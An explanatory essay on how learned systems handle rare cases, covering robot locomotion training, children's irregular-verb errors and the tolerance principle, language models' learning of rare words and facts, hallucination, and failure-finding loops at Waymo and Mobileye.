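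As the policy improves, easy terrains lose weight and the set shifts towards harder ones. This process, called particle filtering, needs no extra simulation because the attempts that train the policy are also used to calculate the weights.

The upper limit of 0.9 suits learning new abilities but does not help with rare failures. A terrain on which the robot makes good progress 95% of the time gets little weight, even if the robot falls the other 5%. Raising reliability to 99% and beyond requires a curriculum that keeps returning to terrains the robot can usually cross.

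Lee and colleagues also had to train a policy that could not see the ground. When they trained it directly with reinforcement learning, it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time. So they first trained a "teacher" policy that received information available only in a simulator, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and the force of any push. The teacher learned quickly by trial and error.

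A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the sensors of the real robot. It received a short history of sensor readings, because the way a leg has just moved gives clues about the ground. The student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the correct action for each state the robot reached. Training minimised

(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary of the terrain − student's estimate of it)².

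Because the student was in control, its training data included the consequences of its own mistakes. Training on such data limits the drift that affects policies learned by imitation.

The policy was trained in a simulator that contained only rigid ground, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. When a foot hit the front of a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next attempt, although nobody had programmed this reaction. The reaction covered many kinds of obstacle, including ones that hit the middle of its shin. In a forest, a conventional controller often failed on branches and mud, while the learned policy did not fail. Indoors, the robot could climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that it had never carried in simulation.

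The same policy controlled two robots in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which nobody could physically help a robot that fell. It completed four one-hour missions without a failure. This was impressive in 2020 but is little evidence of high reliability. Even if both robots walked throughout every mission, a policy that fell once every ten hours on average would have a 45% chance of completing the eight robot-hours without a fall.

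The policy also had a weakness much like that of new walkers. "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will," Lee and colleagues wrote. More practice on rough ground could not have fixed this, because none of the robot's sensors could detect the edge in time.

### How Boston Dynamics uses falls to train Spot

Companies that sell walking robots can also learn from falls in the real world. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, combines a learned policy with an older controller that plans movements using a mathematical model of the robot.

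The older system compared dozens of possible plans in less than a millisecond and chose the one with the highest score. It achieved "a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours", but engineers who changed the scoring to prevent one kind of fall risked causing others. The learned policy makes these choices instead and leaves the model-based controller the work it already does well.

Engineers develop the learned policy in a repeated cycle of training and testing. They train it in more than a million simulations with randomly generated conditions, such as different stair sizes, surface roughness and friction. They then test the new policy in increasingly difficult simulated scenarios, for example by reducing friction until the robot can no longer cross the floor. They also test it in hundreds of scenarios that the existing software handles well, to make sure it has not become worse at any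 of them.

A policy that passes goes to a fleet of test robots, which run day and night for a combined 2,000-plus hours a week. They walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors, and in simulated weather. When one falls, engineers try to reproduce the fall in simulation. If they succeed, they add the situation to the training set or the test set and train the policy again. Customers receive the policy after thousands of hours of simulated and real use. Developers of driverless cars and robot arms also collect failures for training.

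Boston Dynamics reports that the learned policy made Spot less likely to fall, including on very slippery or irregular surfaces, but does not give a new time between falls.

This loop can only fix falls that the simulator can reproduce, so a fall caused by physics missing from the simulation may remain unexplained. The loop also has fewer falls to work with as the robot improves. A fleet running for 2,000 hours a week would produce about four falls a week if Spot fell once every 500 hours, but only one every two and a half weeks if it fell once every 5,000 hours.

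### Choosing training conditions by predicted danger

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much faster than a fleet of robots encounters them, provided that the training curriculum can find them. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, ANYbotics, September 2026) describes a method that predicts which conditions are likely to lead to trouble and trains the policy on them more often.

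The method starts with a safety cost, which the simulator calculates at every moment. The cost rises when the robot's body tilts by more than 60 degrees, when a leg folds to within 35 cm of the centre of the body, or when a thigh or shank (lower leg) touches something. The total future cost from time t is

G_t = c_t + 0.99 c_(t+1) + 0.99² c_(t+2) + …

The robot acts 50 times a second, so a penalty two seconds in the future counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

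A separate neural network, the safety critic, learns to predict the distribution of G_t from the robot's current state. It estimates 32 quantiles, which are values that divide the possible outcomes into equally likely groups. The method then averages the two highest quantiles, which represent roughly the worst 6% of outcomes.

This upper-tail average can reveal dangers that an ordinary average hides. Suppose one staircase always produces a penalty of 1, while another produces no penalty 95% of the time and a penalty of 20 the other 5%. The overall average is 1 on both staircases, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is 1 on the first and 20 on the second.

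The method averages these predictions over each simulated run, and then over up to 128 recent runs with the same terrain type, difficulty level and walking command. This gives each combination a danger score. Its priority P is

P = 0.7 × danger + 0.2 × time since last use + 0.1 × lack of past use,

with each term rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given type of terrain, the probability of choosing combination z is

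p(z) = 0.3/m + 0.7 × P(z)/ΣP,

where m is the number of available combinations. The first term makes sure that no combination disappears from training, in case the critic is wrong about it. The method also stores random events, such as pushes or changes in friction, and reuses stored events 40% of the time, favouring those from dangerous runs.

Ovinnikov and colleagues kept the policy's reward the same so they could compare curricula without changing the policy's objective. They began prioritising dangerous conditions only after an ordinary curriculum had reached its highest difficulty level. In the 10% of states that the critic rated most dangerous, the robot's body hit something within two seconds 6.9 times as often as it did overall.

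#### Results in simulation

The strongest alternative was a learning-progress curriculum, which favours conditions in which the policy's average reward is rising. In simulated tests, a run of up to 40 seconds counted as a failure if the robot's body touched something. When the tests were weighted towards harder terrain, the failure rate was 8.80% with an ordinary difficulty curriculum, 6.19% with the learning-progress curriculum and 4.81% with the safety curriculum. When they were weighted even more heavily towards the hardest terrain, the safety curriculum reduced failures only from 7.19% to 6.69%.

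These differences are uncertain. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained each type of policy six times with different random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.77 percentage points for the safety curriculum and 1.00 for the learning-progress curriculum, while their averages differed by 1.38 points. The safety curriculum had the highest average success in all six test conditions, but the same trained policies were tested in each, so the six results are not independent. Using the upper-tail average also gave better results than using the ordinary average, but Ovinnikov and colleagues caution that results varied too much between seeds to attribute the gain to that choice alone.

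Late in training, the curriculum assigned only about 3% of the practice to different combinations of terrain and difficulty than the learning-progress curriculum did. If the improvement is real, a small change in what a policy practises can noticeably affect its failures, though reusing dangerous events may also have contributed to the improvement.

#### Results on real robots

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested three policies from each curriculum on a real ANYmal robot, which crossed a 25 cm high step 100 times with each policy. The robot hit its shank in 29.0% of crossings with the learning-progress curriculum and in 10.7% with the safety curriculum. All three safety-curriculum policies did better than their learning-progress counterparts.

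But foot scuffs doubled, from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings. The safety cost had penalised contact with the thigh and shank but not with the foot, and the robot appears to have shifted some of its contacts to the foot. The scuffs were about as common as with the ordinary curriculum, and far less harmful than a fall. A curriculum of this kind reduces the failures that its designers chose to measure, but may increase others.

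On a real staircase, the robot hit its shank in 33 of 50 trips up and down with the ordinary policy, and in none of 50 with the policy trained with the safety curriculum. Foot scuffs fell from 14 to 7. The robot completed 49 trips with the ordinary policy and all 50 with the safety-trained one, so the trial provides little evidence about how often either policy fails completely.

### Building new terrain from failures

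The safety curriculum can select only from terrains its designers have provided. In *FCTS* (October 2026), Palghat Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues described a method that creates new terrains for parkour, in which a four-legged robot climbs, jumps and balances across obstacles.

The method runs the current policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of test terrains and finds the point where the robot most often stops. It records the cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, pictures of the scene and a height map of the surrounding ground. A language model uses these records to write three new training terrains. One reproduces the failure, another varies the shape of the ground while keeping the same difficulty, and the third combines the two. Half of the next training run uses these terrains, and the other half uses older ones so that the policy retains what it has learned.

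Training on one failure might prevent progress on others, so the method keeps every version of the policy and can return to an earlier one. It treats the versions as a branching tree. To decide where to continue, it compares branches by

Q + c × √N_parent / (1 + N_child).

Q is the estimated best average progress on the test terrains for a branch. N_parent is the number of times the search has visited a version, N_child is the number of times it has visited the branch leading from that version, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried. Running several branches in parallel allowed about 25 training runs in 24 hours, compared with five when they ran one after another.

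Palghat Parameswaran and colleagues tested the resulting policies in simulations built from scans of real sites. At a site covered in debris, the success rate rose from 28.4% with the best alternative to 85.8% with the new method on routes of medium difficulty, from 14.9% to 44.7% on hard routes, and from 0.8% to 11.4% on very hard ones. Results were mixed at a second site, which had exposed beams and large gaps. On one route, the new method succeeded in 10.2% of attempts, compared with 25.0% for an existing method that also used a language model. On the other, it succeeded in 27.7%, compared with 23.8% for the best alternative.

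Palghat Parameswaran and colleagues did not train on the sites, but they did use them to choose the policy. For each site, they tested the saved versions on its scanned terrain and selected the best one. This is realistic if an operator can scan a site in advance, but the scores may be too high for a robot that arrives at an unknown site. A real Spot also crossed a course with a pallet, a raised block and stairs, but this was a demonstration and does not provide a success rate.

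### Humanoid robots on flat and difficult ground

Humanoid robots have less room for error than four-legged ones because they balance on two feet. Two papers tested policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy to copy many human movements while adapting them to the ground. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to walk forwards and backwards over slopes, stairs and stepping stones using depth cameras.

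| Test | Setting | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: five movements on flat ground | Simulation | 150 of 150 |
| Wang and colleagues: the same movements on slopes, boxes and stairs | Simulation | 1,551 of 1,650 |
| Wang and colleagues: running on stairs with 15 cm steps | Simulation | 9 of 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues: whole obstacle course | Simulation | 20 of 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues: whole obstacle course | Real robot | 6 of 10 |

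The success rates that Wang and colleagues measured depend heavily on the input distribution. The same policy succeeded in every trial on flat ground, in 94% of trials on uneven ground, and in 30% when running on the tallest stairs. Walking succeeded in at least 97% of trials on every type of terrain. An average over the five movements is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of any one of them, and it would change with the mix of movements.

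When Wang and colleagues repeated the terrain tests in a second simulator, the success rate fell by 4.9 percentage points. Delaying the robot's map of the ground by 200 milliseconds reduced the success rate from 94% to 83%. They demonstrated 35 types of movement on the real robot but did not repeat them often enough to estimate a success rate. An external monitor checked for dangerous movements during these demonstrations.

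Zhang and colleagues ran repeated trials on a real robot and found a much lower success rate than in simulation. Each successful run covered about 200 metres in two minutes. The robot's foot is 21 cm long and the stepping stones were only 25 cm wide, so a small error could end a run. Two of the four failures happened on the stones and one at the side edge of the stairs. The fourth happened because a 2 kg load swung on its hook and pulled the robot farther off balance than the forces used in training had. The real course had a gentler slope and a lighter load than the simulated one. These differences should have made it easier, so they cannot explain the lower success rate.

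Zhang and colleagues also show why training loss is a poor guide to reliability. They trained versions of their policy without one or both of two techniques. One technique reduces the influence of cameras facing away from the direction of travel, and the other hides the sides of the camera image so that the policy learns to cope with narrow stairs. By the end of training, all the versions matched their teachers' actions about equally well. But on the simulated course, the full version succeeded in all 20 runs, while the version with neither technique failed in all 20.

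The robot completed six of ten 200-metre runs, or roughly one failure every 390 metres if failures are equally likely throughout the course. To complete 999 of 1,000 runs, it would have to fail only once every 200 km, about 500 times less often. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the course was much harder than an ordinary floor. But a humanoid working in homes or on building sites will sometimes have to climb narrow stairs or carry a swinging load, and how much these failures matter will depend on how often it does so.

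## How rare words, forms and facts are learned

Much of what a robot learns on gentle stairs still applies to a staircase steeper than any it has practised on. In language, how much earlier learning helps with a rare case depends on the kind of case.

Some rare cases follow a general rule. Someone who hears the verb "google" for the first time can form its past tense. Other cases are exceptions to a rule. Nothing about "go" suggests that its past tense is "went", so a speaker has to memorise that form and avoid saying "goed". Isolated facts, such as a stranger's birthday, do not follow from any rule.

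A learner who knows a rule can apply it to every case it covers, including new ones. The learner must memorise exceptions and isolated facts one at a time, and usually learns the common ones first. A learner who can't recall an exception will apply the rule and make a predictable error, but one who can't recall an isolated fact can only guess or admit ignorance.

### Children's errors with irregular verbs

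About 180 English verbs have irregular past tenses. Children typically use forms such as "went" correctly for a while, then begin to say "goed" as well, an error that linguists call overregularisation. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5% and stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years.

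The study explains errors such as "goed" by a combination of memory and rule. When a child remembers "went", the memory blocks the rule of adding "-ed". When the child fails to retrieve "went", the rule applies and produces "goed". Consistent with this, the errors begin at about the age when children start to add "-ed" to regular verbs reliably. Children also make fewer errors on the irregular forms that their parents use most.

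*Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier version of the study, lists every irregular verb used by a boy called Abe. His error rate of 23% was the highest of the 25 children with individual records. He said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" four times. He made errors on 59% of his uses of the 40 verbs that he used fewer than ten times, and on 21% of his uses of the other 26. Those 26 verbs made up 93% of all his uses, so his overall rate is a poor measure of his errors on the rare ones.

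Researchers disagree about how common these errors are. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that three children, including Abe, went through substantial periods of overregularising, which low overall averages can hide. Yang (2023), in *A User’s Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, cites a rate of 8–10% from another study. The rate also depends on the method of averaging. In the 1990 data, the median child's rate was 2.5%, but pooling all the children's speech gives 7%, because Abe talked a lot and made many errors.

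Overregularisation declines slowly with age. Marcus and colleagues report rates of 2.8% for first-graders and about 0.8% for fourth-graders, and very crudely estimate the adult rate at 0.004%. They suggest that these figures would fit a tenfold improvement in memory for every five years of hearing irregular verbs. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would take another five years of exposure.

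### The tolerance principle

A child who says "goed" must already treat "-ed" as a general rule, even though many of the verbs that children hear most are exceptions to it. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a formula for how many exceptions a rule can survive. According to Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, learners extend a rule over N items to new items only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

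e ≤ N / ln N.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts different words, so a verb counts once however often the child hears it.

The derivation assumes that speakers store exceptions in a list, with the most frequent first, and check the whole list before applying the rule. Each exception therefore delays every regular word. The alternative is to have no rule and store all N words in one list.

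Suppose word frequencies follow Zipf's law with β = 1. The word at position i then makes up a share 1/(i·H_N) of all uses, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Finding it takes i steps, so the average search without a rule takes

T_list = N / H_N.

With a rule, finding an exception takes e/H_e steps on average, and a regular word takes e steps. Weighting these by the number of words of each kind gives

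T_rule = (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e.

The rule saves time as long as T_rule is less than T_list. Replacing H_N with ln N and simplifying gives Yang's formula.

For N = 100, the average search takes 19.3 steps without a rule. A rule with 21 exceptions shortens it to 17.8 steps, but a rule with 24 exceptions lengthens it to 19.8. Yang's approximate formula gives a limit of 21.7, or 21 whole exceptions, while solving the original equation gives a limit of 23.

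The share of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls as the vocabulary grows, from 4 in 10 words to 21 in 100 and 144 in 1,000. In a sample of speech addressed to children, 127 of the 1,022 verbs used in the past tense were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147 exceptions, so "-ed" qualifies as a rule.

A learner can also adopt a rule early and abandon it later. Many English verbs allow the pattern in "give me the book", but some, such as "donate", do not. Ten of the 40 most common verbs that Yang considers do not allow it, which is just within the limit. Sixteen of the top 50 do not, which exceeds the limit of 12. Young children do overuse the pattern, in sentences such as "I said them no". As their vocabulary grows, they should stop treating it as general and memorise which verbs allow it.

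Some rules apply to a small minority of words. The German plural ending "-s" applies to about 3% of common nouns, yet speakers use it for new words such as "iPhone". Yang argues that when no rule covers a whole set of words, learners divide the set, for example by gender or final sound, and look for rules within each part. Once narrower rules cover most nouns, few exceptions to "-s" remain. This freedom to divide the words makes the theory harder to test, so Yang requires independent evidence that children already know the distinctions used.

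### Tests of the tolerance principle

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control every word. In one Yang describes, children learned nine invented nouns, for which the limit is four exceptions. Almost all the children extended the regular plural to new nouns when five nouns were regular and four were exceptions, but none did when three were regular and six were exceptions. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes a similar test with 14-month-old infants. The predicted limit for 16 sentences was 5.77 exceptions, and the infants learned a word-order rule when five of the sentences were exceptions but not when six were.

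Recordings of children's speech fit less well. In *Intolerant Data*, Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022) counted the verbs that eight children had used up to their first recorded overregularisation. By then the children must have learned the "-ed" rule, so the number of irregular verbs they had used should have been within the limit, but this was true of only one child. Another child, Adam, had used 306 verbs, 62 of them irregular, when the limit was 53.

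Yang replies that the recordings are incomplete samples. Irregular verbs are among the most common in English, so a recording will probably capture most of the ones a child knows while missing many regular verbs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they may have recorded only a small fraction of each child's vocabulary. Their counts are therefore weak evidence against the principle, but the same uncertainty makes the principle hard to confirm from natural speech.

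Ma and colleagues also object that search times depend on which words are the exceptions. In their example, seven of ten verbs are exceptions, above the limit of four. Their arithmetic gives exceptions too little weight, but the objection still holds when this is corrected. With each verb weighted by its frequency, the average search takes 3.4 steps without a rule. With a rule, it takes 3.8 steps if the three regular verbs rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, but 3.2 if they are the three rarest. A rule can therefore save time even when there are more exceptions than the formula allows.

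Yang acknowledges a similar puzzle in one version of the noun experiment, where the five regular nouns were also the most common. Memorising all nine nouns would have been faster, yet the children still formed a rule. The infants heard all their sentences equally often, which also violates the assumption of Zipf's law. Yang calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective". The formula may describe well when children form rules, even if saving search time is not the reason they do so.

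Language models do not seem to have the same threshold. Friedman and colleagues trained small models on three-word sequences, each followed by the same words in a different order. Most sequences followed one reordering rule, and the rest followed another. As the share of exceptions grew, accuracy showed no significant jump at Yang's limit and was often high well beyond it. The models also needed thousands of examples, whereas infants in an earlier experiment learned a rule from eight sentences heard four times each. However, the test compared the main rule with an order that never appeared in training. A model that had learned both the rule and the exceptions could pass, so the test does not show which pattern the model would extend to new words.

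### Removing a rare construction from the training text

A language model that handles a rare sentence correctly may have memorised similar sentences or may be applying a more general pattern. To tell which, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed a rare construction from the training text and tested whether models could still learn it (*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*).

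One study used phrases such as "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and a number normally comes before an adjective. A search of a 100-million-word collection found 2,448 examples, about 0.02% of its utterances.

The test used 2,027 sentences that contained the construction and that people had rated as clearly acceptable. None of the tested phrases appeared in the training text. Each had four incorrect variants, which for this example would be:

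- "a five beautiful days" (wrong order)
- "beautiful five days" (no article)
- "a five days" (no adjective)
- "a beautiful days" (no number)

A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four variants, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. The score was

(1/length) × ln(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone).

Dividing by the second probability stops a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common.

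Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the 2,448 examples of the construction passed 47%. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words passed none, so short word sequences alone cannot explain the result. The models trained without the construction also scored phrases such as "a blue five pencils", in which the adjective describes each object separately, lower than other examples, as people do.

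The search might have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald checked whether a few would be enough to teach the construction. They rewrote 300 of the examples in an ungrammatical word order, such as "five beautiful a days", and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed on either word order. Rewriting all the examples did not teach the ungrammatical order well either. Models trained that way passed 37% of its tests, but 43% of the tests of the real construction, which they had not seen.

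#### Which common phrases helped

Misra and Mahowald then removed related phrases from the training text, one type at a time, and measured how the scores of the correct phrases changed. They replaced what they removed with other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

| What they removed | Number of cases | Effect when the construction was also absent |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
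| Phrases such as "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large fall |
| Plural measurements treated as singular, as in "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large fall |
| Random text, as a control | 571,874 | Smaller than the large falls |

The models had therefore learned that a plural quantity can act as a single unit, and had applied this to a construction they had never seen. Removing phrases that use a plural quantity this way from the training text made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. These changes had less effect when the training text included the construction itself.

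Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with many different words in the construction and the other with more repetition. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples of the construction, although varying only the numbers in it made little difference.

These results show that the frequency of a rare form can be a poor guide to how well a system handles it, because the system learns much of what it needs from more common forms. Even so, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points without direct examples, and models trained on them still failed 30% of the items. The experiment covers one English construction and tests grammar, not meaning.

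Learning what not to say may be harder for models. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they "coerce, but do not preempt". Models can fit a word into a pattern where it does not normally belong, but when speakers consistently use one form instead of another, models do not learn to avoid the form that speakers don't use.

### Testing models on rare words

A model also has to learn what each rare word means, which it cannot work out from grammar alone. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how accuracy changes with the number of times a word appeared in training. The test covers nouns and verbs that appeared anywhere from once to more than 512 times.

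A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote sentences for each word. The benchmark pairs sentences and swaps the words being tested:

- **Word meaning:** "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The two words have similar frequencies in the training text.
- **Inflection:** "He couldn't sleep last night" becomes "He couldn't sleeping last night".
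- **Agreement:** "The strategist analyzes" becomes "The strategists analyzes".

The model under test passes when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing succeeds half the time. The inflection and agreement tests also include forms that never appeared in training, such as the plural of a noun that appeared only in the singular.

One occurrence may not be enough to show what a word means, so Algayres and colleagues used the large model to filter the items in the meaning test. They gave it a training sentence with the word replaced by an invented one, "blick", and asked it which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept only the items it solved repeatedly. This makes the test fair, but it also excludes words whose training sentences give little evidence of their meaning. Accuracy on all rare words would probably be lower.

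They tested eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million, making 16 models in all. The next table shows how far average accuracy fell from the most common words to the rarest.

| Test | Fall after 10 million words | Fall after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Inflection | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

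Scores fell least for agreement, where one rule covers many words, and most for meaning, which a model has to learn separately for each word. Even so, models scored above chance on words they had seen only once. They may have used clues from parts of the words, or learned something from the single example.

Models trained on more text also did better on words that appeared the same number of times in training. A word that appeared twice in 100 million words was easier than one that appeared twice in 10 million, presumably because the model had learned the surrounding words better. Adding data on common cases can therefore improve performance on rare ones, even without new examples of them.

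#### Why models differ more on rare words

Algayres and colleagues compared designs by dividing the gap between the best and worst models on the rarest words by the gap on the most common words. For word meaning, this ratio was 1.4 after training on 10 million words and 3.8 after 100 million. A test made up mainly of common words would therefore have failed to show most of the difference between the designs.

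Part of the explanation may be that every model gets nearly all the common words right, so their scores on those words cannot differ much. The ratio also depends on only the best and worst of eight designs, so one unusually poor model could change it a lot.

How models divide text may also contribute. Most language models read text as tokens. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) compared token-based models with ones that read one character at a time. The models had to distinguish real words from plausible inventions such as "monding". After training on 10 million words, the largest token-based model was right for 83.6% of common words and 68.6% of rare ones. The largest character model was right for 99.0% and 93.3%.

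The weakness largely disappeared when models had much more training and were tested on words in ordinary sentences. In that setting, a token-based model with a billion parameters, trained on 825 gigabytes of text, scored about 98% on both common and rare words. Results from small models therefore may not apply to large ones in normal use.

### Isolated facts

Training on many people's birthdays does not help a model predict another person's. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the person, place or thing in a question and the one in its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents.

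Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant training documents. They based the estimate on the models of 2022, so it does not show how current models perform, especially those that can search for information.

#### The link between unseen facts and false statements

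A model that does not know a fact may invent one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that such inventions, known as hallucinations, can follow from good text prediction even when the training text contains no errors. The argument has four steps:

1. Some facts in new text will not have appeared in the training text. Call their share of all factual statements p(U).
2. A calibrated model gives each type of statement about the probability with which it occurs in real text. About p(U) of its factual statements will therefore be ones it has not seen before.
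3. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false.
4. Nearly all these new statements will be false, so the hallucination rate is roughly p(U).

The Good–Turing estimate links a model's false statements to facts that appear only once in its training text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in that text are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. About 20% of the birthday statements in new text will then be about people whose birthdays the model has not seen. If the model also generates unseen birthdays about 20% of the time and picks each date at random, about one in 365 of those guesses will be right, so almost 20% of all the birthdays it generates will be false.

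Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on strong assumptions, which *Innovation* (2026) restates. True statements must be very few compared with plausible false ones, and every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true. Real facts are often easier to guess. Even if a French politician's birthplace is missing from a model's training data, "France" is a good guess. A weaker version of the argument allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, by up to a fixed factor.

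The bound also does not apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as the sum of two numbers, although models sometimes get those wrong too. It gives little information about facts that appear many times in training, because the model could have learned them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that answer questions, without assuming that they work by predicting the next word. In one example, three popular models were asked for the title of a researcher's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

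#### Declining to answer

Despite the bound, a model could avoid inventing facts by repeating only those in its training text and otherwise saying "I don't know". It would not be calibrated in the sense the argument requires, because it would generate fewer new statements than real text contains. After pretraining, developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure.

Ordinary tests can discourage a system from answering "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of success raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

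Declining to answer reduces false statements but does not add to the facts a model has learned. Whether declining raises coverage depends on the use. A medical assistant that refers an unfamiliar question to a doctor may have handled it acceptably, while a reference tool that gives no answer has failed. A model that declines often may also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

#### Looking facts up

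Retrieval gives a model relevant documents when it is asked a question, so it does not have to remember the answer from training. Searching and reading are general skills that a model can learn on common questions and apply to rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents were in the training data.

Algayres and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval in their word test, adding a training sentence that contained the rare word before each test sentence. On the meaning test, this raised average accuracy by about five percentage points for words seen fewer than eight times. It usually lowered accuracy for more common words and on the grammar tests, so adding text to every question would have made the models worse overall.

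Retrieval can still fail on rare facts. The right document may not exist, or the search may miss it or return one about someone else with the same name. If the search finds the right document 98% of the time and the model reads it correctly 99% of the time, the model answers correctly from the document in about 97% of cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also applies its analysis to models with search, because they must still produce a response when the search does not settle the question.

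## Finding rare failures and training on them

Developers improve a learned system by finding cases in which it fails and training it on more cases like them. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Detect a failure or a near miss.
2. Group it with other failures that have the same cause.
3. Gather or generate more cases of that kind.
4. Retrain the system on them.
5. Check that the failure has gone and that nothing else has got worse.

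Boston Dynamics repeatedly finds cases where its Spot robot falls and trains the system on them. Failures can come from ordinary use, from simulation, or from people and programs that deliberately try to make the system fail.

### Why the loop slows down

If engineers need k examples of a failure mode to repair it, and the mode causes a fraction r of attempts to fail, they need about k/r attempts to collect the examples. With k = 50, that is about 50,000 attempts for a mode that affects one attempt in 1,000, and five million for one that affects one in 100,000. Repairing the rarer mode also prevents only a hundredth as many failures.

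Engineers can collect examples of many failure modes at once. After T attempts, they will have repaired roughly the modes that occur in more than k/T of attempts, and the remaining failure rate is the combined frequency of the rarer modes. This is the same sum as the unseen share of cases, with T/k in place of n. So if failure modes follow Zipf's law and each repair fixes only one mode, more attempts reduce the failure rate as slowly as more data reduces the unseen share.

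*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a sceptical essay on learning from robots at work, cites a Xiaomi robot whose success rate at inserting self-tapping nuts rose from 90.2% at launch to 98% about four months later. The failure rate fell about fivefold, less than the tenfold drop needed to add one nine of reliability. The essay argues that most robots at work produce little useful data. Customers want success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, so companies simplify the task until the robot nearly always succeeds, and after that it rarely meets anything new. Homes are an exception because robots keep meeting unfamiliar situations there.

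### Failures found on the road

Robotaxi companies use software to look for failures because people cannot watch every mile. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a company statement, describes a "critic", a learned system that reviews millions of miles of driving a week and flags anything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Clumsy driving is much more common than crashes, so flagging it gives engineers more cases to study than crash reports alone. Waymo also uses feedback from passengers and local communities.

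An earlier company statement, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes the rest of the loop. Waymo generates better ways of driving for the events the critic flags and adds them to the training data. Waymo then tests the retrained system in simulation, where the critic checks whether the problem is fixed, and the system goes through a safety review before release.

Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But the critic, the simulator and the driving system all derive from the same large model. If that model misreads a type of situation, the car could mishandle it and the critic could miss the mistake. Passenger complaints don't have this weakness because they don't come from the model. Waymo does not give failure rates before and after specific repairs, so outsiders can't judge how well the loop works.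 Its cars have repeatedly entered construction zones, which suggests that a failure can keep recurring despite the loop.

Mobileye focuses on finding out why a system fails. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), another company statement, introduces two tools for finding scenes that expose a weakness and producing more of them.

The first tool, Meteor, searches millions of hours of recorded driving. When it finds a failure, such as an object on the road that the system did not detect, it proposes an explanation. For example, the system might give too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road surface. Meteor then searches the recordings for other scenes that fit the explanation. If these scenes confirm a systematic weakness, it collects them for training.

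The search matters because one failure is seldom enough to identify the cause. A car that misses a box at dusk may have trouble with boxes, poor light or distant objects, and each problem needs different training data. Meteor ignores combinations of events so unusual that they will probably never recur.

The second tool, Genario, generates artificial versions of the scenes that Meteor finds, varying the objects, road layouts, lighting and weather. Mobileye gives no results from before and after training with either tool.

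### Robots that learn from corrections and practice

Research on robot arms provides better evidence because the arms fail often enough for researchers to count the failures and because the papers report success rates before and after training.

A robot usually begins by copying demonstrations in which a person operates it by remote control. It then tries the task itself while a person watches and takes over when it is about to fail. The next round of training includes recordings of these corrections, which show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. Good demonstrations rarely show this.

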